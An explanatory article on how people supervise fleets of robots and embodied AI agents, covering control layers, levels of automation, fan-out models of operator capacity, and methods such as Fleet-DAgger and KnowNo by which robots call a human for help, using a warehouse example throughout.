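# Human supervision of multi-robot and embodied multi-agent AI systems

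## What these systems are and where a person can stand in them

Human supervision of multi-robot systems means directing several robots at once while they run partly on their own. People set the goals, monitor the robots, step in when something goes wrong, and are responsible for the result. Engineers study it for logistics, manufacturing, construction, and search and rescue. Many of its questions, such as which jobs to leave to a machine, are old ones about automation, but they change when one person supervises many machines that must also coordinate with each other.

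In a hypothetical warehouse, six wheeled carts carry bins and two humanoids carry a long shelf unit between them. A pallet slips off a rack and blocks aisle 3. The nearest cart stops and notifies every robot whose route runs through that aisle. Most of the carts divert to aisle 5, but one has no other route, and the humanoids are already in aisle 3 with a load too long to turn. One person in an office some distance away sees three alerts on a screen. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) work through a similar case in which a pallet blocks an aisle on a car assembly line and a remote supervisor oversees several segments of the line.

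Each of the eight machines is an embodied agent, meaning a robot, vehicle, drone or simulated body that senses its surroundings and acts in them under software control. *Multi-Agent Embodied AI* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which sensors take in the scene, software interprets it and plans, motors change the scene, and the sensors pick up the change. Robots that share supervisors but may work separately form a fleet. "Team" fits better when they coordinate distinct jobs, and "swarm" when a person commands a large group as a whole.

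The person in the office is the supervisor. Most of her work is supervisory control, in which she gives an instruction, the robots carry it out by themselves, and she monitors and corrects them. Backing the stuck cart out of the aisle with a joystick is teleoperation. If the cart's own collision avoidance also acts on the wheels while she steers, she and the software have shared control. An intervention is anything she does that changes what the robots are doing, from answering a question to stopping them all. The stuck cart's alert is a call for help. A coordinator, often a program that runs on a large language model, may turn her goal into a task for each robot. Because she may not answer in time, every robot needs a fallback, which is what it does by itself when it cannot continue. A cart can brake and wait, but a humanoid in mid-stride may have to step on the spot to stay upright.

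Workload is the demand that a task places on the supervisor's attention, senses, speech and movement. Situation awareness is her understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Both affect whether people have meaningful human control, which requires that they understand and can influence a system well enough to be responsible for what it does.

### Three ways for robots to depend on each other

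How closely the robots depend on one another matters a good deal to their supervisor. In their 2017 survey, *Control sharing in human-robot team interaction*, Musić and Hirche classify robot teams as uncoupled, loosely coupled or tightly coupled, and the warehouse contains all three kinds.

Carts on separate delivery runs are uncoupled, meaning they share little besides a supervisor. She can stop one without disrupting the rest, but intervening takes her attention away from the other robots, so nobody is watching cart 6 while she steers cart 4.

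Carts that share an aisle must coordinate. Nguyen and colleagues list four requirements for coordination: two robots must not claim the same space, a job must not start before the job it depends on has finished, some actions must happen together, and all the robots must follow the same version of the plan. Intervening on one cart can therefore affect others. If the supervisor sends a cart down aisle 5 by hand, she may put it in a slot that another cart has reserved, so her order has to be checked and recorded in the same way as the robots' own decisions.

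The humanoids with the shelf are tightly coupled, since the load transmits each one's movements to the other. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish this case from ordinary coordination by asking whether one robot could still finish its own part if the other were taken away. They also describe an analysis of two HRP-2 humanoids carrying an object. With the leader walking at 0.1 metres per second, the follower had about 0.72 seconds to take its next step if the pair was to stay stable. In simulation the follower began to walk after about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell. Stopping only one of the pair might well make the other fall, so a supervisor needs a stop command that treats the two as one machine, and onboard software that can find a safe way to end the motion.

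### Layers, and the speed of each

Designers usually split the control of such a system into layers, and the layers run at very different speeds. At the top is the goal. In the architecture of Musić and Hirche the goal often takes the form of a cost that the robots should keep low:

$$J = \int_0^T L(x,\alpha,u)\,dt + V(x(T),\alpha(T))$$

Here $x$ stands for the robots' positions and other physical states, $\alpha$ for their roles, $u$ for the commands to their motors, and $T$ for the time allowed. $L$ measures penalties that build up during the task, such as energy use, and $V$ measures what is still wrong at the end, such as a bin in the wrong place. A supervisor who moves an urgent order to the front in effect rewrites $L$ or $V$, and may do so a few times in a shift.

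The level below the goal allocates tasks and coordinates the robots, on a timescale that Nguyen and colleagues put at anywhere from under a second to minutes. The next level down is motion planning. In one method for moving a formation of robots past obstacles, the planner took a median of 0.35 seconds to find a new arrangement, while each robot corrected its own path 20 times a second. The lowest level is fast onboard control. Helix, a control system for humanoids, turns camera images into movement commands 200 times a second and adjusts the joints about a thousand times a second.

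A person can intervene at any layer except the last. She can change the goal, reassign a job, pick a different behaviour for the group, or steer one robot, but she is too slow to balance a humanoid. In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, a walking humanoid tolerated a constant delay of only 3 milliseconds when all its control ran on a remote server, and 25 milliseconds when the fastest part ran on the robot. Human reflexes are far slower than either. So even when a person teleoperates a humanoid, she supplies the movement of the arms and body while onboard software keeps the robot balanced.

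Designers must also choose where the allocation happens. In central coordination, one program, such as a fleet manager on a server, has information about all the robots and jobs and assigns the work. In distributed coordination, each robot chooses its own jobs and the robots resolve conflicts by exchanging messages, often through an auction. In a method called CBBA, each robot lists the jobs it could do, bids on each according to its estimated benefit, and exchanges bids with its teammates until no two robots claim the same job. The total value of the resulting assignment is at least half of the best possible, provided that the robots' information is accurate and that extra jobs bring diminishing returns.

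Central coordination makes consistent group behaviour easier to achieve, but the whole system depends on one component. Distributed coordination is harder to design but keeps working through more failures. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulated game of humanoid football, robots that chose their roles locally reassigned them in 2.3 seconds, against 5.1 seconds under a central scheme, and played as well with more than half of their messages lost. A central program gives the supervisor one place to look and one place to send an order. In a distributed system, someone has to assemble the overall picture for her, and her order takes effect only when it has reached every robot concerned. Musić and Hirche favour a mixture, with the person as the central element and distributed control among the robots.

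### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Writers on automation use three phrases to describe a person's position relative to a machine. In the most common usage, a person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot act without her approval or steering. She is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while she watches and can stop or redirect it. She is "out of the loop" when it acts and she cannot affect the outcome in time.

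Control engineers sometimes distinguish "in the loop" from "on the loop" differently. Musić and Hirche put a person on the loop if she works at the level of goals and makes discrete choices, and in the loop if she supplies continuous physical input, such as with a joystick. A supervisor who must approve every detour is in the loop by the common definition but on the loop by theirs. Saying that a system "keeps a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the definition and the layer of control are specified. Our warehouse supervisor could be in the loop for exceptions to the plan, on the loop for routes and out of the loop for balance, all in the same minute.

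Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a finer division, a ten-level scale that engineers still use. The table follows the version in Musić and Hirche and applies it to a cart that must find a way round the pallet.

| Level | What the computer does | The cart at the blocked aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does everything | The supervisor drives it out |
| 2 | Offers all the options | It lists every open route |
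| 3 | Offers a selection | It lists the three shortest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It proposes aisle 5 |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It waits for her approval, then takes aisle 5 |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It takes aisle 5 after ten seconds without a veto |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It takes aisle 5 and reports the change |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her if she asks | It takes aisle 5 and reports on request |
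| 9 | Acts, and informs her if it decides to | It reports only if its software rates the change as important |
| 10 | Acts entirely by itself | It takes aisle 5, and she has no part in the matter |

A single number can't show that a system automates some functions more than others. A cart may detect the pallet unaided but need permission to go round it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore gives separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It argues that these levels need to be chosen carefully because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Musić and Hirche conclude from this line of work that high automation is desirable for acquiring and analysing information, but that in decision-making it tends to make people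 complacent, weaken their skills and leave them less aware of the situation.

Rating each of the four functions separately is better than giving one overall level, but it still describes one person and one machine. Eight robots with four functions each have 32 settings, which may change during a job. The bigger problem is that the robots compete for the supervisor's time. If every cart runs at level 6 with ten seconds for a veto, and three carts start their countdowns while she is reading the humanoids' alert, all three may run out before she sees them. The carts are then working at level 7 in practice. At level 5, they would instead stand idle in a queue for her approval. Her actual authority over one robot depends on what the other seven need at that moment, which is why researchers give so much attention to fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once.

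The scale also does not distinguish between an order to one robot and an order to the group. Musić and Hirche note that the work of commanding robots individually grows with their number, while the work of commanding them as a group need not. The scale does not cover coordination among robots either. For example, two carts may each need approval to change route, yet decide which goes first through a narrow gap without involving a person.

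### How much the surveys say about people

Recent surveys of embodied multi-agent systems mostly classify system designs rather than fill these gaps. *Generative Multi-Agent Collaboration in Embodied AI* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extrinsic collaboration, between several bodies, from intrinsic collaboration, between several AI models inside one system, where one model might plan and another check the plan. Hybrid designs combine the two. Extrinsic collaboration can be centralized or decentralized. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, define a multi-agent system as decentralized, so a fleet under one central planner fits the first survey's terms more easily than the second's. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a control engineering perspective, treating each agent as a "brain" that decides and a "body" that acts, and sorting designs into open-loop,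 closed-loop and double-loop.

Wu and colleagues give people little space in their scheme. People appear mainly as a source of feedback, for example when a robot measures its own uncertainty and asks for help, and also in a paragraph on open challenges. The table of representative work lists human feedback for only two of its 24 systems. This may reflect the systems that researchers have built as much as the survey itself.

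Nguyen and colleagues go further, devoting one of their four main headings to human intentions, expectations, responsibilities and control, and asking how an approval can remain traceable to the person who gave it. They rate nearly all the earlier surveys as covering interaction with people partly or not at all. Authors make such comparisons to justify their own survey, but the count from Wu and colleagues' table is consistent with theirs. They mostly report a gap on supervision itself, since it remains unclear how people could intervene in time across a fleet of humanoids.

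Research on human-robot interaction starts with the people. Dahiya, Aroyo, Dautenhahn and Smith (2022) surveyed systems with more than two agents, counting people as agents. According to the University of Waterloo's summary of their work, *Exploring the World of Multi-Agent Human-Robot Systems*, they compare systems by team size, team composition, model of interaction, means of communication and how the robots are controlled. This scheme distinguishes one supervisor with eight carts from three supervisors with eight carts, which a count of robots and AI models would not. But the papers they reviewed date from 2015 to 2020, before language models began to allocate tasks among robots. Their survey hardly describes the coordinator, which the newer surveys cover in detail while hardly describing the supervisor.

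There are six views about where a person belongs in relation to these layers. In the first, she attends to each robot in turn. In the second, she leaves the robots alone until they request help. In the third, she commands the group as a whole, and in the fourth, she shares control with the robots from moment to moment. The fifth puts an AI coordinator between her and the robots. In the sixth, people set limits in advance and rely on the robots to keep themselves safe within those limits. Supporters of these views disagree about how many robots one person can supervise, whether people notice trouble and improve things when they intervene, who has the final say and answers for the outcome, and how to test whether supervision works.

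## One person attends to each robot in turn

In the oldest arrangement, the supervisor gives each robot her full attention in turn. She checks one, instructs it, and leaves it to work while she moves on to the next. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, call this the sequencing style. They compare it to air traffic control when the robots are very capable, but with very simple robots it amounts to teleoperating one while the rest wait.

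A supervisor who attends to each robot in turn has looked at any given cart and its job within the last few minutes. She may notice that the cart is moving quickly towards a dead end, which its own software would register as progress. She corrects that cart directly, so no program has to work out what a group order implies for it. If the cart later damages a rack, the log can show who last instructed it, what was on her screen and what she told it to do. A person who moves a hundred robots with one command can explain much less about any of them. Attending to one robot at a time gives the supervisor a real chance at the understanding and influence that meaningful human control requires.

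Each visit takes time, and the other robots carry on while the operator is busy with one. The number of robots she can supervise this way depends on how many she can visit before the first one needs her again.

### Inside a visit

Suppose the supervisor has just finished with cart 2. She scans the fleet and picks cart 5. She regains the context by finding out where cart 5 was going, what it is carrying and why it has stopped. Then she decides what it should do, enters the command and moves on.

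Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed that interaction time has four parts: monitoring and selecting, switching context, solving the problem, and expressing the command. In their experience, expressing the command is a minor part once there are several robots. The first two parts hardly arise with ordinary desktop software. Both should grow with the fleet, because the operator has more robots to scan and more half-forgotten situations to recall.

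### From two times to a number of robots

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) begins with a curve that plots a robot's effectiveness against the time since its supervisor last paid attention to it. For a cart, effectiveness could be the speed at which it approaches its goal. Effectiveness falls over time, and the neglect time $NT$ is how long it takes to drop to the lowest level the designer will accept. The interaction time $IT$ is how long the supervisor then needs to raise it again.

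One full cycle for one robot lasts $NT + IT$, and she is busy with that robot for $IT$ of it. The robot therefore takes up this share of her time, which Olsen and Goodrich call robot attention demand:

$$RAD = \frac{IT}{NT + IT}$$

Her whole attention is 1, so the number of identical robots that would use it up is the fan-out:

$$FO = \frac{1}{RAD} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each cart runs acceptably for 4 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is $FO = (240 + 30)/30 = 9$. While the first cart runs, the operator has time to attend to eight others for 30 seconds each before returning to the first.

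The formula lets designers compare improvements. Another minute of neglect time would raise fan-out from 9 to 11, whereas an interface that cut each visit by 10 seconds would raise it to 13. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing the robots down also raises fan-out, because a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle and so has a longer neglect time. However, less work may get done. At a fan-out of 9, the supervisor's knowledge of a cart can be 4 minutes old, which considerably weakens the argument from knowledge.

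Measuring neglect time turned out to be awkward. Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots at random places, gave them random goals, and timed them until they arrived or got stuck. The results were too high. Real users redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end ahead, and they set it short, safe goals because they did not trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, $AT$, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Unlike neglect time, it includes periods when the robot is working while its user watches or steers it:

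$$AT = O \cdot IT + NT, \qquad FO = \frac{AT}{IT}$$

$O$ is the fraction of the interaction during which the robot is also active. A car moves nearly all the time that its driver is steering, so $O$ is about 1, but its neglect time is so short that one person cannot drive two. A factory robot stands still during setup, so $O$ is 0, and then runs for days. For our carts, $O = 1$ gives 9 again and $O = 0$ gives 8. She still has nine carts to look after when $O = 0$, but the one she is visiting stands still, so only eight are working at any moment.

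To test the equation, Olsen and Wood had students race to find targets in simulated mazes, using three kinds of robot with the same controls. If the equation holds, activity time divided by fan-out should be the same for every kind. The ratio was 3.06 for a robot that stopped at the first obstacle and 2.88 for one that planned a path around obstacles, even though fan-out rose from 1.46 to 5.11. The equation fit less well when they sped up one kind of robot. Fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and the ratio fell from 3.51 to 2.53. They took this as a sign that monitoring and switching take less effort when fewer robots are active. If so, an interaction time measured with two robots is too short to use in a calculation for nine.

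*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) adds users' distrust to the model by splitting neglect time into the time a robot can manage by itself and the time a person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the two times diverge. The study found that the two most common earlier models overestimate fan-out. By the simple formula, a supervisor who returns to each cart after 90 seconds manages four carts, even though each could have run for 240 seconds.

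### Waiting, switching and mixed fleets

The basic formula leaves no time for waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied drones, where a delay can mean losing the vehicle, and added a waiting time $WT$:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1, \qquad WT = \sum WT_Q + \sum WT_{SA}$$

$WT_Q$ is the time a vehicle spends in the queue while the person deals with another. $WT_{SA}$ is the time it spends in trouble without the person noticing. The person's thinking time during a visit counts as part of $IT$.

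Suppose three carts stop behind the same pallet. The supervisor goes to the first at once, the second waits 30 seconds and the third waits 60, so the average wait is 30 seconds. If that is typical, $FO = 240/(30 + 30) + 1 = 5$. With an average wait of 90 seconds, $FO$ falls to 3.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones with one of four kinds of decision support. Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Drones waited mostly because the person had not noticed a problem. Only three people used each kind of support, so the exact percentages are not reliable.

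Putting the waits in the denominator gives a cautious estimate because it counts some of the supervisor's time twice. When cart B waits because she is busy with cart A, her time with A counts both as A's interaction time and as B's wait. Cummings and Mitchell meant the result as a more conservative upper limit than the original, not as the exact number of vehicles a person could control.

Switching also takes time, because the supervisor must rebuild her understanding of each robot she returns to. If the 30 seconds in our example left this out and it takes another 15, the answer drops from 9 to 6. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately. Their software recorded when a person began to work on a drone, but the cursor movements did not show when she understood its situation.

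Fleets also contain different kinds of robot. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) describes how Goodrich and other colleagues extended the model to cover both switching costs and mixed types. The effect of mixing is easiest to see by adding up the share of the supervisor's time that each robot takes. Each of our carts takes one ninth. A humanoid that needs a minute of attention after every minute alone takes half, as much as four and a half carts, which leaves room for four carts. Even when the shares add up to less than 1, the supervisor may not reach every robot in time. If one cart occasionally needs a two-minute visit, the humanoid will be in trouble before she gets back to it, however much free time she has on average.

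### What changes when robots depend on each other

All of these calculations assume that the robots are independent. Under a similar assumption, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect and interaction times to identify the largest team one person can manage and which mixed teams are feasible. *Teams*, part of an online survey of human-robot interaction, therefore treats fan-out as an upper bound for independent robots of one type and "only a designer guideline".

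The assumption fails in the warehouse. Carts that share an aisle tend to stop together, so they need the supervisor at the same time even if their average neglect time stays the same. One instruction to the front cart may also release the two behind it, which saves her work. The humanoids with the shelf can't take separate turns, and their shared neglect time ends when either of them gets into difficulty.

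*Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) gives an example of how timing can matter more than averages. Three semi-autonomous cars follow one route through a city, and an operator must drive each car through every traffic circle. She can drive only one at a time, so the cars must be spaced so that no two are in circles at once. If the cars take different routes, finding the most compact spacing is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the cars can pull over, each can wait its turn before a circle. But if the surrounding traffic dictates their speed, Nickerson and Skiena conclude that the operator should send them through the city one at a time. The average neglect and interaction times could be the same in all of these cases, yet in the last she can supervise only one car at a time.

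### Choosing the right robot

The formula also assumes that the two averages are fixed and that the supervisor always goes to the right robot next. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, found problems with both assumptions, even though their robots had independent tasks. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze and had to leave it within eight minutes. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for analysing sensor data.

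Interaction time hardly changed with team size, but neglect time rose steeply. People with two robots kept adjusting routes, which cut neglect periods short, while people with eight sent their robots on longer errands and left them alone. As a result, the basic formula's estimate of fan-out rose almost linearly with the number of robots in the session that supplied the data. This is a serious defect in a tool for predicting how many robots to buy. People also got worse at choosing which robot to serve. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate the best choice at each point, and the share of people's choices that matched it fell as teams grew.

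Their reply was to measure three things instead of two. Interaction efficiency covers what happens while the person attends to a robot, and neglect efficiency covers how the robot performs while she is elsewhere. For the latter they use average performance as well as time:

$$\overline{NI} = \frac{1}{NT}\int_0^{NT} E[NI(t)]\,dt$$

Here $E[NI(t)]$ is the robot's expected performance after nobody has attended to it for time $t$. Two carts may both last 4 minutes unattended, but one may work at full speed until the end while the other slows down from the start. The third measure, attention allocation efficiency, is how well she divides her time among the robots. It includes how long she takes to choose a robot, how often she chooses well, and how long robots wait because she has not noticed them.

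The best team size in the study was between four and six robots, and none of four existing methods consistently predicted it. The version with waiting times gave fairly steady estimates that were too low, as expected if it counts some of the operator's time twice. A simulation built from all three kinds of measure followed the observed trends in objects collected and robots lost, though it slightly underestimated performance and was least accurate when extrapolating from two-robot teams. The third measure therefore seems to help, but a designer still needs data from teams close to the size in question.

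Software that directs the supervisor to the right robot may not help. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014) analysed experiments in which guidance towards a demonstrably better strategy failed to improve performance. They had earlier suggested that people do worse when they switch between robots on instruction than when they switch by choice.

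People also abandon turn-taking when it stops working. In one of Goodrich and colleagues' experiments, 23 people each guided three robots to a series of goals. In the most complex mazes, poorly automated robots had neglect times too short for the operator to visit all three in turn. The operators instead spread the robots out and guided whichever one was near a goal, and they did better than a turn-taking model had predicted. This is good evidence that people can adapt, but it gives little support for attending to each robot in turn.

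### More than one supervisor

If one person cannot attend to all the robots in time, an organisation can add another person. Search-and-rescue teams often use two or more people for a single robot, so *Teams* suggests that one could ask how many people a given number of robots needs.

Two supervisors can divide a fleet in advance or share it. If they divide it, each knows her own robots and is clearly responsible for them, but one may sit idle while robots wait for the other. If they share it, whoever is free takes the next robot. This should shorten the waits, but a supervisor may have to take over a situation her colleague created, and the two may give conflicting orders. Sharing therefore loses some of the continuity and clear responsibility that make individual attention appealing.

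Whetten and colleagues tested a shared pool of robots with people and modelled a fixed assignment in a simulation, but did not compare the two directly. In the experiment, 16 people worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, using six robots to search for simulated bombs. In half of the trials, they also had eight robots that cleared mines. Either member of a pair could command any robot, and each robot obeyed the last order it received. Pairs cleared only slightly more mines than people working alone (an average of about 30, compared with 28), partly because the remaining mines became harder to find. But each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and felt less time pressure.

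Many pairs also divided the work without being told to, with one person taking mines and the other bombs. Pairs that shared the mine-clearing robots more unequally found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89, but there was no such relationship for bombs. The sample is small, and good pairs may simply have been quicker to specialise, but it looks as if people given a shared pool of robots tend to create something like a fixed assignment for themselves.

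Treating fan-out as a target is a problem because a supervisor with nine carts is busy for every second of the 270-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. She would reach that limit at about six carts.

Whetten and colleagues used their simulation to explore how a supervisor's spare time might affect performance. A robot's performance rose steadily during a visit and declined steadily afterwards, and a supervisor with free time could return before it reached the minimum. Total performance was highest when a single supervisor left about half of her capacity unused. Two supervisors with five robots each also outperformed one with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication between them. The best amount of slack depends on the assumed curves, and the model leaves out errors and the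 effects of switching between robots. The reason slack helps applies beyond this model. Fan-out is the number of robots that a person can keep just above the acceptable minimum, so with fewer robots she can keep each one well above it.

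## Robots call a person when they need help

A supervisor who visits nine carts in turn spends much of her day looking at carts that are doing well. In supervision by exception, she leaves each cart alone until it calls for help, so a cart that never has a problem takes none of her time.

This can save the supervisor a lot of time. Suppose each cart needs 30 seconds of help about once every 20 minutes. Nine carts then take less than a quarter of her time, whereas visiting each one every four minutes took all of it. She also doesn't have to scan the fleet for trouble, which Olsen and Wood counted as part of every visit. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones waited mostly because nobody had noticed their problem, and a prompt call removes that delay.

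Calls for help also help engineers improve the robots' software. Robots that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If the supervisor steers cart 5 past a half-open door, engineers can use the recording to retrain all the carts, and none of them should need to call about such a door again. Robots call when their software is at its weakest, so the recordings cover what it most needs to learn.

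According to *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), robots at Amazon and the warehouse robotics vendors Nimble and Plus One already call remote operators when the robots are at risk or cannot make progress. Robotaxi companies do much the same. These companies' practice shows that the arrangement is usable, but it is weak evidence of how well it works, because they all have a commercial interest in the idea that robots rarely need people.

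### How Fleet-DAgger divides people among robots

A robot's policy is the software that turns what it senses into an action. Engineers can train a policy to imitate recordings of a skilled operator, but those recordings contain only the situations the operator gets into. A small error takes the robot into an unfamiliar situation, where it makes a bigger error. An older method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), deals with this by collecting human actions in the situations the robot itself reaches. Fleet-DAgger extends the idea to many robots that share one policy and a few human supervisors.

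The system needs a rule for which robots get help first. Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods that differ in how they calculate each robot's priority score. Hoque and colleagues propose a version that uses failure, uncertainty and risk. Robots that have already failed come first because they are stuck until somebody resets them. Robots in situations where the policy is uncertain come next. To measure uncertainty, engineers train several networks on different parts of the data and compare the actions they output. Larger differences give a robot a higher score. Robots that are likely to fail soon, according to a separate network trained on recorded failures, come last.

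The system then repeats the following steps many times:

1. It scores all the robots and sorts them.
2. It leaves people where they are if they are in the middle of a reset, have been steering a robot for less than a set minimum time, or are with a robot that still has a high priority.
3. It sends each free person to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
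4. While people steer, it records each situation and the action they chose.
5. It retrains the shared policy on everything recorded so far, and all the robots use the new version.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$D^{t+1} = D^t \cup D_H^t, \qquad \pi_{\theta_{t+1}} = f(\pi_{\theta_t}, D^{t+1})$$

where $D^t$ is the data collected up to time $t$, $D_H^t$ is the new set of human actions, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current parameters $\theta$, and $f$ is the training procedure.

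Suppose two supervisors share our six carts. Cart 2 has tipped over, cart 5 faces an unfamiliar heap of boxes, and cart 6 is heading for a wet patch. One supervisor resets cart 2 and the other steers cart 5. Cart 6 has to wait, although its accident may be the one a person could still prevent. Early in training, the system instead leaves failed robots idle for a while so that people spend their time steering, which produces training data, rather than resetting robots, which doesn't.

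### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues judge such systems by the return on human effort, which compares what the fleet achieves with how long people spend helping it:

$$\text{ROHE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\sum_t \sum_i r_i^t}{1 + \sum_t h^t}\right]$$

$M$ is the number of people and $N$ is the number of robots. In the experiments, $r_i^t$ is 1 if robot $i$ completes a task at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. $h^t$ is the number of people helping robots at time $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible runs. If two people share eight robots that complete 400 tasks with 99 minutes of help, the return is $\frac{2}{8} \cdot \frac{400}{100} = 1$. If the robots need only 49 minutes of help for the same tasks, the return doubles.

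The measure leaves out the time people spend waiting for a call, although their employer pays for it. Because $M$ is in the numerator, hiring a third person who never helps would raise the score. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing ways to use a given group of people, but not for deciding how many to hire.

The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and ten simulated supervisors, which were fully trained policies, not people. The three tasks were walking with a humanoid, walking with a four-legged robot, and turning a cube with a robot hand. The proposed version completed more tasks during training than any alternative, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times higher. Hoque and colleagues then tested the trained policies for another 10,000 time steps without supervisor control. The table gives the number of successes.

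| How the policy got its training data | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance demonstrations only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Help for randomly chosen robots | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Help by uncertainty, then failure | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Help by failure, uncertainty and risk | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The simulated supervisor itself | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The policy in the first row received extra demonstrations to match the time supervisors spent helping in the proposed version, and it still failed almost completely. This is strong evidence that interventions make good training data. The evidence that robots should choose when to get help is weaker. Random help did almost as well on the humanoid and better on the hand, where the proposed version kept resetting robots that soon dropped the cube again.

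More supervisors helped only up to a point. One supervisor for 100 robots did nothing but resets and still fell behind. In the two walking tasks, 50 supervisors achieved little more than 25 did, and 10 gave the best return on human effort.

A smaller test used four real robot arms, which pushed a cube to a target while two of the researchers helped over the internet. The proposed version was again ahead, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the margin was small partly because people vary in which of two equally good pushes they choose. This makes the policy uncertain, so the robot asks for help it does not need.

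### Deciding when to ask

A robot needs a threshold for deciding when to call a person, and a threshold picked by feel gives no estimate of how many mistakes the robot will make without calling. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that sets the threshold from data. A large language model proposes four possible next actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Language models often give a high probability to a wrong answer, so KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that measures how wrong the model tends to be and sets the threshold accordingly.

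Engineers first collect a calibration set of $N$ situations like those the robot will meet, and label the correct action in each. The score of each situation is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action, so a high score means that the model did badly. If the engineers will accept an error rate of $\epsilon$, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position $(N+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up. This score is $\hat q$. In a new situation $x$, the robot keeps every action $y$ whose probability $\hat f(x)_y$ is high enough:

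$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat f(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}$$

If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it calls a person.

Suppose engineers calibrate our carts on nine situations, in which the model's probabilities for the correct action were 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.15. They want the carts to be right at least 80% of the time, so $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$. The eighth-lowest score is $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$, so a cart keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.35. At the fallen pallet, the model gives 0.48 to taking aisle 5, 0.37 to waiting, and 0.15 in total to the other three options. Two actions meet the threshold, so the cart calls a person. If the model had given 0.78 to aisle 5 and 0.17 to waiting, only aisle 5 would have met the threshold, and the cart would have set off for it. A stricter target leads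 to more calls. With a target of 90%, the threshold drops to 0.15, so the cart would keep both actions and call even with these probabilities.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the correct action will be among those that remain. If the person always picks it when it is there, the robot will choose correctly at least that often. The basic guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee would hold for their particular set with 99% confidence. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. In the longer tasks, the score is based on the step where the model gave the correct action its lowest probability, and the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

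The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. New situations must resemble the calibration set, so carts calibrated on dry floors have no guarantee after a leak. The text describing the scene to the model must be accurate, and the robot must be able to carry out the action it chose. In a kitchen test, KnowNo's plans were right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only about three-quarters. The person must also answer correctly, which is less likely if they are in a hurry.

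A threshold calculated for one version of a model may not be valid for the next. Engineers who retrain the carts after each batch of interventions therefore have to recalibrate each time. The case for supervision by exception depends on both calibrated thresholds and learning from interventions, but the learning makes the thresholds somewhat harder to maintain.

KnowNo robots also asked for help often. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It chose correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so robots in a warehouse with clear instructions should ask less often. Still, these tests can't show that robots can work without help most of the time.

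### Asking in a team

Treating a team as one big robot makes the method unmanageable. If each robot has 28 possible actions, a team of 15 has about $5 \times 10^{21}$ combinations. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents a planner, S-ATLAS, that avoids this by having the robots choose one after another. Each robot's language model receives the task and the choices made so far. Each robot has its own set of remaining actions, so the supervisor can see which robot is unsure. The guarantee still covers the team's whole plan.

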